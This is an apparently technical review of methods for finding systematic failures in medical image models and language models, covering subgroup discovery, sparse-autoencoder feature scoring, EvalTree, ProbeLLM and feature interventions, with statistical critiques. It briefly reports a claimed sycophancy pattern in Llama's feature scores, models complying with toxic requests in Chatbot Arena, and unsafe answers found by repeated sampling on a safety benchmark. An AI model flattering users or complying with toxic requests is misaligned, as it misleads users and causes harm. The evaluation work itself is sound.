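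In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested Domino on more realistic failures in another chest X-ray dataset. In one experiment, they trained a cardiomegaly model on data with very few side views of enlarged hearts. The table shows the share of images with the planted property among the top ten in the best-matching subgroup and among all errors.

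| Planted failure | Best subgroup, image embeddings | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged hearts rarely shown from the side | 62% | 30% |
| Collapsed lungs confused with support devices | 57% | 47% |
| Wrong labels on some frontal views | 67% | 67% |

Discovery clearly helped with the side views, helped a little with the devices and gave no advantage with the wrong labels. Adding the recorded type of view to the embeddings raised the first figure to 76%, but an auditor may not have a label of that kind.

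### Retraining on the pacemaker subgroup

Subgroup A10 had the second-lowest accuracy, 76%, and many of its images showed a pacemaker. Bissoto and colleagues suspected that the model relied on pacemakers, so they retrained it with groupDRO, a method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group. They used membership in A10 as the group label and kept the pacemaker annotations, available for 200 test images, for the final evaluation.

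Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. The paper gives no confidence interval. If the sample had 100 patients with an enlarged heart and 100 without, each figure would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, as large as the improvement.

Both models classified the same images, so the uncertainty of the improvement depends on how often they disagreed. In a sample of 200 images with pacemakers, split evenly between the classes, 3.2 points amounts to about six more correct answers. The p-value would be 0.36 if the new model corrected 18 errors and made 12 new ones, but 0.03 if it corrected six and made none. A smaller sample or an uneven split would add to the uncertainty. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the discovered labels helped. Retraining with a random group of the same size would be a useful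 control.

### Gaps created by grouping on predictions

A more basic problem with the audit's main claim is that grouping images by a model's predictions produces accuracy gaps even when the model works as it should. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) explains that in a well-calibrated system, predictions with confidence p are correct about a fraction p of the time.

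Suppose such a model makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.6 and 1,000 with a confidence of 0.95. Two hospitals each supplied half of the images at each confidence level. The model's accuracy is 77.5% at both hospitals, but an auditor who clusters the images by prediction will find one group with 60% accuracy and another with 95%.

This 35-point gap is almost 19 standard errors wide, so it would appear again in held-out data and remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Like the difference between the Dutch student clusters, it is real, but it only shows that the model makes more mistakes when it is less sure. An auditor could have learned that from the scores without clustering.

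Subgroup A5, the worst in the cardiomegaly audit, looks like a case of this. Its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%, so the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in it. When all predictions are positive, accuracy equals the share of patients who have the disease, which was 61% in A5. The model's overall results imply that about 58% of its positive predictions across the whole test set were correct, so its predictions in A5 were no less accurate than its positive predictions overall.

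Changing the embedding to BiomedCLIP made almost no difference to this subgroup. The worst subgroup again consisted mainly of positive predictions, with an accuracy of 61% and an AUROC of 0.67, the same as A5. The 2025 paper reported a similar subgroup in skin images, with 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions and an accuracy of 5%. At that accuracy, the model must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant.

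Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in disease prevalence cannot explain all the gaps, because sensitivity, specificity and AUROC also varied and do not depend on prevalence. But selecting images by the model's predictions can affect all three. A group of only positive predictions has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, however good the model is.

AUROC falls when a group contains only a narrow range of scores. Suppose a calibrated model assigns each of the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 100 patients. Its AUROC is 0.84 for all 400 patients but 0.70 for the 200 who scored 0.6 or 0.9. According to the paper, the audit's only significant AUROC gap was in A5.

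### Which gaps remain

A rough correction is possible with the published figures. Across the test set, about 58% of positive predictions and 91% of negative predictions were right. If a subgroup differed from the full test set only in its share of positive predictions, its accuracy would be the average of these two numbers, weighted by that share. The table compares this expected accuracy with the actual accuracy for five of the subgroups. The shares and expected values are approximate because they come from rounded results.

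| Subgroup | Description | Positive predictions | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 98% | 59% | 61% (± 3 points) |
| A10 | Positive predictions, PA view, pacemakers | 44% | 76% | 76% (± 6 points) |
| A9 | Women, support devices, positive predictions | 28% | 82% | 77% (± 3 points) |
| A2 | Side views, otherwise unknown | 12% | 87% | 83% (± 3 points) |
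| A7 | PA view, otherwise unknown | 7% | 89% | 92% (± 2 points) |

The gaps for A5 and A10, the two worst subgroups, disappear. A10's AUROC was 0.87, slightly above the overall figure, so there is little sign that the model was worse at recognising enlarged hearts in this subgroup. The best remaining candidate for a real gap is A9, whose accuracy is about 5 points below expected. That is roughly three standard errors, about the threshold for significance after a Bonferroni correction for 15 subgroups. A2's shortfall of 4 points would probably not meet that threshold. The other ten subgroups are within about 3 points of their expected accuracy.

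Even A9's gap could shrink, because the correction treats all positive predictions as equally reliable. A score just above the 0.5 threshold is less reliable than one of 0.95, and A9 may contain many scores near the threshold.

The claim that discovery exposes larger gaps than recorded attributes therefore depends heavily on one subgroup, A5. Without it, accuracy in the discovered subgroups ranges from 76% to 92%, a spread of 16 points, compared with 15 points for the recorded attributes. After the same rough correction, the recorded groups range from about 5 points below expectation, for patients with edema, to about 5 above, for patients with a collapsed lung, which is at least as wide as the corrected range for the discovered subgroups.

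A subgroup with many errors can still be useful for monitoring, whatever the cause. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a specialist, which for A5 would mean having a doctor check most of the subgroup's positive predictions. Their advice is less convincing when it relies on a subgroup's description. The model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in A0, described as men with a high BMI, and 17% in a BiomedCLIP subgroup described as older patients. The team proposes manually assessing patients with these characteristics. But when patients are grouped by their recorded attributes, the model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in all men, 47% in patients with a BMI above 40 and 45% in those over 60, close to its overall rate of 47%. A description can therefore fit a subgroup without identifying where the model fails, as in the user study of everyday photos.

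An auditor can avoid the problem by clustering on embeddings alone, or at least by measuring how much of a gap the predictions explain. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses a model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy on a dataset. An auditor who applied this method to a subgroup would look for accuracy below the model's average confidence there, rather than for low accuracy itself. Raw model probabilities are usually too high, according to the paper, so the auditor would have to calibrate them first. Bissoto and colleagues call the model's confidence in A5 "systematically inflated". If its average score there was well above 61%, the model is miscalibrated on that subgroup, which the accuracy gap alone does not show.

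Some evidence suggests that image properties can separate good from poor performance without using predictions. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by how their signal divides between coarse structure and fine detail. As a control, they assigned images to clusters at random while keeping each cluster's size and share of sick patients the same. AUROC varied more across the real clusters than across the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. A similar control would suit the cardiomegaly audit if the random clusters also kept each subgroup's distribution of predictions.

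Another safeguard is to name the suspected property and label the images for it without looking at the predictions, as Olesen and colleagues did with chest drains. Their clusters also came from a representation that carried information about the predictions, but they didn't depend on those clusters to compare groups of men and women in which the same proportion had drains.

### Extending discovery to image segmentation

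A segmentation model outlines a structure, such as a tumour, by classifying every pixel. Subgroup discovery is harder for these models because an outline can be partly right, and one image may contain several objects. Zhang and colleagues criticise methods that give each image a single error score, because a single score makes it hard to analyse failures on individual objects.

Researchers first applied the idea outside medicine. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2024) looks for objects that a model repeatedly mislabels in street scenes, such as pedestrians labelled as parking meters.

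*SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extended discovery to medical segmentation. Several of the researchers had also worked on the cardiomegaly audit. They sorted the possible sources of systematic error into categories, then adapted discovery methods to segmentation and tested them on four kinds of controlled failure and two real-world cases, with explicit criteria for success. The adapted methods could identify systematic errors without manual annotations.

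Segmentation scores can also create gaps that have little to do with a model's quality. A common measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the true and predicted outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If a model outlines a square lesion one pixel too far to the right, the score is 0.90 for a lesion 10 pixels wide and 0.98 for one 50 pixels wide. A method that groups images by the size of the predicted outline would find a gap between small and large lesions even if the model misplaced every outline by the same distance.

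*Med-SegLens* looks for the causes of segmentation failures in a model's internal features. It compares models across brain scans of healthy people, adult and child patients, and patients from sub-Saharan Africa, and finds that some features are shared while others are specific to certain populations. Adjusting the features that caused mistakes restored performance in about 70% of failure cases without retraining.

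## Language model benchmarks: measuring performance by internal feature

A language model benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring rule, and its result is usually a single average. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2026) cites a model that scored 54% on the mathematics benchmark MATH but between 27% and 74% on its separate topics. Topic labels reveal such gaps, but a question about trigonometry may also involve dates, foreign names or long numbers, which benchmarks rarely label. The paper's method, Competency Gaps, instead groups questions by the model's internal features, treating each feature as a label that applies more or less strongly to every question.

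### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so it makes a poor group label. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large set.

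Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Each token has 768 activations, and the autoencoder has 6,144 features. An autoencoder of this kind makes two calculations:

f = TopK(W<sub>e</sub>x + b<sub>e</sub>)

x̂ = b<sub>d</sub> + Σ<sub>c</sub> f<sub>c</sub>d<sub>c</sub>

The first line encodes the activations x. W<sub>e</sub> holds 768 weights for each feature, and b<sub>e</sub> holds one offset for each. TopK keeps the eight largest results and sets the other 6,136 to zero. The second line reconstructs the activations as x̂. Each feature c has a direction d<sub>c</sub>, a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each of the eight active directions by its strength f<sub>c</sub>, then adds them together with a constant b<sub>d</sub>. Training adjusts all these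 weights to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total strength of the features.

The autoencoder can use only eight features per token, so it reconstructs the activations best if each feature captures a common pattern, such as sports statistics. A person may not recognise the pattern.

The features have no names at first, so researchers collect the passages in which each feature is most active and ask a language model to summarise what those passages have in common. The resulting description therefore fits these passages but may fit poorly where the feature is less active.

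Kerrigan and colleagues' tool ranks features by the classifier's error rate on the articles that activate them. Some of the five doctoral students who tried it found features they could not interpret, as well as features with high error rates where the model's errors seemed reasonable. The excerpts on screen were too short for them to tell whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

### Scoring a feature

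Competency Gaps first measures how active feature c is in question i, averaged over the question's n<sub>i</sub> tokens so that long questions do not count for more:

s<sub>ci</sub> = (1 / n<sub>i</sub>) × Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>c</sub>(x<sub>ij</sub>)

The model's performance on the feature in one benchmark is then an average of its scores m<sub>i</sub>, weighted by activation:

χ<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub>s<sub>ci</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ci</sub>

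Here is the calculation for four invented questions and a feature for cooking times:

| Question | Tokens | Total activation | Activation per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long to roast a chicken | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A train timetable | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The price of eggs | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The capital of Peru | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 1.0 and the weighted scores to 0.2, so the model scores 20% on this feature. It answered three of the four questions correctly, but the chicken question, which it got wrong, carries 80% of the weight. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σs)² / Σs², gives 1 / 0.66 ≈ 1.5, so the result is about as reliable as one from 1.5 equally weighted questions.

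A feature's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on all benchmarks in which it is active. If the model scored 20% on cooking times in one benchmark and 60% in a second, the overall score would be 40%, even if the second benchmark had thousands of relevant questions. Bohacek and colleagues call a feature a model gap if its overall score is below e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7%.

### The weakest and strongest features of Llama 3.1 8B

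The team applied the method to five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The main suite had ten benchmarks, covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Llama's autoencoder has about 65,000 features, of which some 45,000 appear in the analysis. These are some of the features at the two ends of its ranking:

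| Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|
| Iteration through sequences in programming | Politely rejecting inappropriate requests |
| The assistant is about to give an example | Keeping professional boundaries while helping |
| The assistant commits to doing its best | Cooking times in recipes |
| | Code that checks for palindromes |
| | The addition operator in calculations |
| | Intuitive understanding |

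In these benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues measure a feature's activation in the question and then check whether the model answered correctly. A low score for "politely rejecting requests" means that the model did badly on questions that activated the feature, such as a logic puzzle with an awkward social setting, not that it was asked to refuse something and failed. Because features for helpfulness score high and features for refusal score low, the team sees a pattern of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The scores do not show sycophancy directly, and treating them as evidence of it goes too far given the team's own warning that an active feature is not a capability.

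Most features also have little to do with most benchmarks. The researchers used a language model to select the Llama features that could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. The share selected ranged from 5% for a benchmark on pronouns to 35% for one on factual summaries.

The same activations can be used to find topics that a benchmark leaves out, and these findings are easier to check. Features for Cuba and for military invasions hardly ever occurred together in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU had no question on the Cuban Missile Crisis, so an audit using MMLU could not detect a performance gap on that topic.

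### Why stable scores can be false

Bohacek and colleagues report no significance test for the feature scores in the main text or appendices. Their main evidence that the scores are reliable is that the standard deviation was only 0.014 when they repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the questions each time.

That figure understates the uncertainty because the reruns share most of their questions. When a random fifth of a sample is dropped, its average varies by only half its true standard error (√(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5), so the true standard error is nearer 0.028. If 45,000 independent features all had the same true score and this standard error, the lowest would typically fall about 12 points below the rest by chance.

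Rare features are a worse problem because they can produce false gaps that look like the most stable results in the audit. Suppose a model is right half the time on every kind of question, and 2,000 features are each active in only four questions. The chance that all four answers are wrong is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, so about 125 of these features will score zero and count as gaps. They will also score zero in nearly every rerun on a subset of the questions, because all four answers are wrong.

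A Bonferroni correction for 45,000 features lowers the 5% significance threshold to about one in a million. To pass, a feature would have to be active in at least 20 questions if the model got them all wrong, or in more if it got a few right. For three of the other models, the team's published examples include only features active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions, which excludes the rarest features. The team states no such minimum for Llama.

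An auditor could add a permutation test by repeatedly shuffling the model's scores among the questions within each benchmark and recalculating every feature's score. The resulting p-values would still need to be corrected for the number of features tested.

### Flagging 115 of 116 categories

The team also argues that the method recovers weaknesses that earlier researchers had documented, such as difficulty with time and palindromes. Their most detailed comparison was with AutoDetect, a tool in which language models write questions for 116 skill categories and grade the answers. Competency Gaps recovered 42 of the 43 weak categories that AutoDetect had found.

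The method also flagged all 73 of the other categories, for a total of 115 out of 116. Flagging 115 categories at random would recover 42.6 of the 43 on average, so the agreement is no better than chance. With Gemma, the method flagged all 116. AutoDetect may have missed some real weaknesses, but an auditor can't identify them using a method that flags every category.

The matching procedure probably explains much of this. A language model matched each category to several features, and a category could count as a gap even when some of its features were not gaps. The paper reports more than 8,000 gaps for Llama, nearly a fifth of the features analysed. If a category had 20 matching features and each had an independent 18% chance of being a gap, there would be a 98% chance that at least one was a gap.

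The count for Gemma is over 10,000 out of about 16,000 features. That would mean the model scored practically zero on most of its features, which is hard to believe for scores averaged over ten benchmarks. The comparison may have used a looser threshold than the published one.

In two further checks, removing the 100 questions most closely tied to the best features lowered the median score by 0.6%, and removing those tied to the worst features raised it by 1.3%. These checks are also weak, because removing mostly correct answers lowers an average, and removing mostly wrong ones raises it, whatever the features mean.

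They also repeated the Llama analysis with Gemma's activations and autoencoder, and found similar themes at both ends of the performance range. For example, Llama's weak feature for "time requirements and duration" resembles Gemma's for "dates and numeric sequences". The team calls this agreement qualitative. With tens of thousands of descriptions, some pairs will match by chance, and they do not report what share of weak features had a counterpart. Running the same comparison on shuffled scores would show how many matches to expect by chance.

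The most direct check was an experiment on Qwen3 4B, which had a low score on a feature for foreign languages and names. The team ran one logic puzzle ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without the names and three times with them. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07, and results from a single puzzle are weak evidence about others. The experiment also didn't test English names, so any effect could come from names in general. Testing whether a feature causes the errors it predicts requires more systematic interventions.

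### Separating weak features from hard questions

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may score low because it occurs in harder questions. For example, a feature for multi-digit numbers will be active in long calculations, which are difficult for most models. The model does perform worse on these questions, but the low score reflects their difficulty as much as the model's ability. The chest X-ray audit had a similar problem because of the model's calibrated uncertainty. Accuracy in the worst subgroup was about the same as accuracy across the model's positive predictions in general.

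One possible adjustment compares each score with an expected score e<sub>i</sub>, such as the average that other models achieved on the same question:

adjusted gap = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ci</sub>(m<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ci</sub>

Suppose other models average 15% on the question about roasting a chicken, 90% on the timetable and 80% on the eggs. The expected score on the cooking feature is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 29%. The model's 20% is 9 points below this expected score, although it is 55 points below the model's plain accuracy of 75%.

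The team ran five models on the same ten benchmarks, so each model's expected scores could come from the other four. Because this adjustment measures only how a model differs from the others, it hides any weakness that all five share, such as being bad at telling the time. An auditor who cares about absolute failures should report both the adjusted and unadjusted scores. The adjustment corrects for wrong answer keys only if the other models also disagree with the key.

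### EvalTree: a statistical test at each skill

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, form groups from the questions and never look inside the model, so their method also works on models whose internals are secret. It builds a tree of skills:

1. A language model reads each question and its solution and writes a phrase for the skill required.
2. A second model converts each phrase into an embedding.
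3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into two to ten groups, then divides each group again, and continues down to single questions.
4. A language model describes each group by summarising the groups below it.

On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric figures.

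EvalTree uses a binomial test to check whether the model's accuracy in each group of questions is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a group if accuracy is significantly below the threshold in that group and in each of its subgroups with at least 20 questions. Otherwise the search moves down the tree. This avoids reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra.

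Each test uses the 5% level, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for the number of tests. They suggest allowing for this when choosing the accuracy threshold, but a lower threshold does not control the probability of a false discovery. The minimum group size is five. With a threshold of 50%, five wrong answers out of five give a p-value of 0.03, so EvalTree would report the group. After a Bonferroni correction for 500 groups, a group would need at least 14 questions to be reported, even if the model answered all of them wrongly.

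The correction would be easy to apply because the tree depends only on the questions and their solutions, so an auditor can build it and count the groups before seeing any of the model's answers. EvalTree also uses held-out data soundly. It places each new question in the tree by the embedding of its skill, regardless of whether the model answered it correctly. Accuracy on new questions in the weak groups was generally below the threshold, as expected.

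Zeng and colleagues also planted ten weaknesses in simulated results, and EvalTree recovered them better than two earlier methods for most lengths of the list of weaknesses. The score combined precision and recall, so a method that flagged everything would have scored badly, which was not the case in the comparison with AutoDetect.

EvalTree uses the same threshold for every skill, so it has the difficulty problem too. Its groups can also reveal faults in the scoring. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of questions about sensitive communication. Many of these were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

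### ProbeLLM: writing new questions

A fixed benchmark may contain only a few questions that activate a suspicious feature. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, get around this by having a language model write more. Their search either moves to topics it has not covered or makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name. It stores each question under the one that inspired it, and chooses which branch v of question u to extend by the highest value of

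p̂(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

where p̂(v) is the share of new questions from that branch that the model failed, N counts the questions tried and β sets the value of exploring. After 100 questions, suppose one branch has produced 30 failures in 60 attempts and another 1 in 5. With β at 1 the second branch wins, by 1.16 to 0.78, because the search knows so little about it. With β at 0.2 the first wins.

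The question writer can run code and search the web to establish the correct answer, and a language model then compares that answer with the audited model's reply. ProbeLLM clusters the failures by question and type of error. To describe a cluster, it gives a language model several typical failures, plus some borderline ones paired with the most similar questions that the audited model answered correctly. People in the user study of image groups did not see such contrasting examples, and many attributed the errors to an unrelated property.

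Llama 3.1 8B failed between 71% and 90% of the questions ProbeLLM generated, depending on which benchmark supplied the initial questions. ProbeLLM sorted the failures it found into 19 clusters of about 13 each, while failures from the existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters of about 60. Huang and colleagues report that human raters confirmed the quality of the questions, grading and clusters.

These percentages do not estimate how often Llama fails in normal use, because the search concentrates on areas where failures are common. The clusters contain only failures, so they also provide no error rates to compare. To measure a performance gap, an auditor would have to test the model on new questions that fit a cluster's description and on questions of similar difficulty that do not.

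### One answer per question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If a model fails a prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent answers is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>:

| Failure rate on the prompt | No failure in 1 answer | In 5 answers | In 150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
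| 20% | 80% | 33% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 22% |

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how generating more answers per prompt changed the results on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. When the number of answers per prompt rose from five to 150, the share of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers that were unsafe barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer about doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n, the unsafe share stayed at 0.63%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290.

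Some of the additional failures may be grading errors. The automated judge that labelled the answers agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200. If it wrongly flagged 0.12% of safe answers at random, 16% of prompts with only safe answers would appear to fail at least once in 150 answers. The same share of Qwen's prompts failed in the longer run after passing the shorter one.

Random grading errors can't explain all of the later failures, however, because the failures are partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the five-answer results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Among the tenth it ranked riskiest, 41% failed, compared with 16% overall. An auditor with a limited budget can therefore focus on prompts that resemble known failures. But the judge might consistently misread certain kinds of prompt, which would also make its errors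 predictable.

One answer per question is usually enough for a feature that is active in thousands of questions, since more answers hardly change the average. For a feature that is active in only three, one answer per question can produce a performance gap by chance. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each of the three correctly, it will get them all wrong 22% of the time, and the feature will score zero. Ten answers to each question would almost certainly include some correct ones, but they would not measure how the model does on other questions with the same feature. Such a rare feature therefore needs new questions as well as more answers.

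## Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests: whether internal features cause the errors they predict

Competency Gaps finds internal features that are active when a language model answers wrongly. Such a feature can identify a group of hard questions without contributing to the mistakes. An auditor who only wants to report a performance gap doesn't need to know whether the feature causes the errors, but a developer who hopes to repair the model by switching the feature off does.

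In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that predict a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions also cause them. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that predict wrong answers, discarded those that seemed to track the format of the test, and altered the rest to see whether the model's answers changed.

### The questions and the margin

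The team used two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and eight datasets on subjects such as common sense, science and medicine. Each question appeared in up to 36 versions, which combined three prompt templates, four orders of the answer options and three ways of responding. Across both models, this gave 1,472,694 prompts. These came from only about 22,500 questions, so they contain much less independent evidence than the same number of separate questions would. The team assigned about 60% of the questions to discovery, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, and kept all versions of a question in the same part.

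The smaller model was right 43.8% of the time and the larger one 58.6%. To detect changes too small to alter an answer, the team also measured the margin:

m = z<sub>correct</sub> − z<sub>wrong</sub>

Here z is a logit, the score the model gives an answer letter before converting scores into probabilities, and z<sub>wrong</sub> is the logit of the highest-scoring wrong letter. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. At a margin of 0.7, the correct letter is about twice as probable as that wrong letter.

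### Ranking features by how well they predict errors

For each feature, the team recorded the highest activation in several parts of the prompt, such as the question, the answer options and the last token before the answer. They then trained probes, simple models that predict something from a network's activations. Four predicted categories, such as whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the margin was low or high. Two others predicted the margin itself and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answer letters.

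The team took up to 100 features with the largest weights from each probe. A feature at rank r received Q / log<sub>2</sub>(r + 1) points. For the four category probes, Q is 2 × (AUROC − 0.5) on the validation questions, so the top feature of a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 received 0.5 points and the third received 0.25.

In a separate test with up to 1,000 features per probe, the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones depended on where the probe looked:

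| Part of the prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question | 0.57 |
| Answer options | 0.66 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.72 |
| The model's written reasoning | 0.74 |

Chance would give 0.5, so the features contain some information about errors, though little of it comes from the question alone. In a typical run, the probes at the last token explained 28.5% of the variation in entropy (how unsure the model was) but only 11.7% of the variation in the margin (how strongly it favoured the right answer).

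### Four artifact scores

A feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons. If a model tends to choose A, for example, a feature that responds to the position of the correct answer will predict its mistakes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each feature on four such artifacts:

| Artifact | Held fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Question and template | Share of the remaining variation in activation that the correct letter explains |
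| Prompt template | Question and answer order | Share of the remaining variation that the template explains |
| Answer order | Question and template | Share of all variation that arises when only the order changes |
| Text content | Nothing | Strongest link with any of several text properties, such as length or topic |

Suppose a feature has these activations on two questions when the correct answer stands at each letter:

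| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each question's numbers average 2. Subtracting that average leaves 3, −1, −1, −1 for the first question and 2, 0, −1, −1 for the second, and the squares of these eight numbers add up to 18. If each number is replaced with its letter's average across the two questions, the squares add up to 17. The letter therefore explains 17/18, or 94%, of the remaining variation.

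The team converted each score into a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, meaning the same combination of dataset, model, layer, autoencoder, response mode and part of the prompt. A feature's artifact risk is the highest of its four percentiles. To be eligible, a feature had to meet five conditions:

- its artifact risk was at most 0.80 in every setting that contributed evidence;
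- it was active on fewer than 95% of prompts in each of those settings;
- it was active on at least 100 prompts in one of them;
- the evidence came from at least two datasets;
- the evidence mostly pointed the same way, with a consistency of at least 0.60.

Consistency is the absolute value of the sum of the signed evidence, divided by the sum of the absolute values. For example, evidence of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2 has a consistency of 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, which just passes.

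The team drew 81,304 candidate features from the question, the answer options, the last token and the written reasoning. Of these, 2,205 were eligible, and the team kept the 300 with the strongest evidence. It then narrowed these to 55 for the experiments using direct logit attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by how strongly its direction favours the correct letter's logit over the strongest wrong letter's. This calculation ignores what later layers do with the feature. Of the 55 features, 26 were still labelled as possible artifacts or as matching a recognisable topic or format.

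The risk score ranks features against each other, so it cannot show how many have artifacts. Even if no feature depended on the format, at least 20% of those in each setting would exceed 0.80. The filter can also discard real causes of errors. A feature that pushes the model towards the letter A may well cause errors, even though it is unrelated to the subject of the question.

### Changing one feature at a time

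To change a feature, the team edited the model's activations at each token in the chosen part of the prompt:

x′ = x + (τ − a) × d

Here x is the list of activations, a is the feature's current strength, τ is its new strength and d is its direction. The team set τ to zero, to the feature's average strength, or to its current strength plus one, two or four standard deviations. For a feature with a current strength of 3, an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the five values of τ are 0, 1, 5, 7 and 11.

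They applied all five edits on up to ten test prompts per setting, choosing the prompts where the feature was most active. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features that were also active on the test prompts.

| Part edited | Features | Edits | Average size of margin shift | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or options | Selected | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
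| Question or options | Random | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

In the question and options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.041 more than random ones did (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.067). They also corrected 0.189% of initially wrong cases, compared with 0.058% for random features, and the confidence interval for this difference also excluded zero. At the last token, the selected features had less effect than random ones.

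Even the favourable results are modest. Adjusting for the size of the edits and other differences reduced the advantage in margin shifts to 0.021, with an interval that included zero. The advantage remained clear only for edits to the answer options. Each combination of feature and prompt went through five edits, so a single combination could account for several corrections. The 35 corrections came from 14 combinations, while the eight by random features came from eight. Counted by combination, the correction rates are roughly 0.38%, and 0.29% for random features.

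Answers rarely flipped, partly because the shifts were small. In more than nine out of ten errors, the model gave the wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. The correct letter therefore had at most 30%, so the margin was at most ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85. The average shift of 0.187 was far too small to make that margin positive.

The edits also had no reliable direction. The average signed shift was +0.002 for edits to the question and −0.005 for edits to the options, so shifts towards and away from the right answer nearly cancelled out. Raising a feature further gave larger shifts on average, but the shift grew at every step for only 51.8% of combinations. When the team changed the template or the answer order, the selected features kept the direction of their effect no more reliably than random ones did. A feature that caused a particular kind of error should have an effect in the same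 direction however the question is laid out.

### A baseline with large effects and few corrections

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) use logit attribution to pick 100 features that favour a wrong answer over the right one, then train a probe on them to detect false statements. They call these features "mechanistically responsible" for the errors, but the method's three stages only locate, rank and probe features, without changing any to see what happens.

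Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to their models, using preset layers instead of the method's procedure for finding them. The method's features predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.775, but sets of 100 random active features reached 0.761, so most of the predictive power did not depend on choosing the right features.

Of the 711 features that the probe used, 679 (95.5%) exceeded the artifact limit in every setting in which the method selected them. The relative scale cannot explain this high share, because each of the four scores puts a fifth of the features above the limit, so at most 80% of all features in a setting can exceed it. For the baseline, 98.9% of all combinations of feature and setting exceeded the limit.

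Changing these features at the last token moved the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as changing random ones. Of 3,650 edits, only five turned a wrong answer into a right one, and nine did the reverse. The probability of the correct letter moved by only about half a percentage point on average. A large change in the margin can have little effect on this probability when the model is already nearly certain. With two options, for example, raising the margin from −7 to −5.24 lifts the correct letter's probability from 0.1% to 0.5%. The comparison with the baseline is not quite even, because its features were typically active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected and random ones.

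### Removing groups of features

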